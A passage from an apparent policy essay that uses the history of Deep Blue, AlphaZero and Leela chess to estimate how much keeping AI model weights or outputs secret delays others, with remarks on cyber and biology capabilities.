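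Withholding a model's outputs also prevents defenders from using it. Anthropic estimated in June that hundreds of thousands of organisations, researchers and maintainers would probably need the most advanced cyber tools. A company cannot serve that many users and keep its model's outputs secret. In October Anthropic moved further towards wide access, with three levels of approval for security professionals. Every leading developer would also have to keep its outputs secret, because a follower can learn from whichever one is the most open.

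IBM and DeepMind kept their finished chess systems almost entirely secret. IBM retired Deep Blue after its match with Kasparov, and DeepMind never released AlphaZero's weights. Outsiders could study some of the systems' games but could not use either system. Deskt
computers still reached Deep Blue's level after eight to nine years and AlphaZero's after a little over two.

Secrecy had little to do with the difference. Deep Blue needed its special hardware for every game, so a PC owner could not have run it even with the complete design. IBM's decision to retire it therefore probably did little to delay chess programs of similar strength on desktops.

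AlphaZero could play on much less powerful hardware. If DeepMind had released the weights in 2017, a wealthy hobbyist could have had a champion-level neural engine as soon as someone wrote the software to run it. Leela's volunteers needed about 14 months to reach a similar level, so withholding the weights delayed people with good hardware by roughly a year. Withholding them made less difference on ordinary desktops, because Stockfish caught up mostly through its own methods.

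Language models are like AlphaZero in this respect, so keeping their weights private should cause a meaningful delay, but only until another developer trains and releases an equally good model.

How much time restricting access buys may depend on the ability. Chess programmers could measure their progress without access to AlphaZero by playing games and counting the results. Cybersecurity is similar, since a program meant to break into a computer either works or fails, and a developer can use those results for training. In biology, a test can take months in a laboratory, so developers trying to catch up may depend more on other people's models and data, and withholding these could buy more time.
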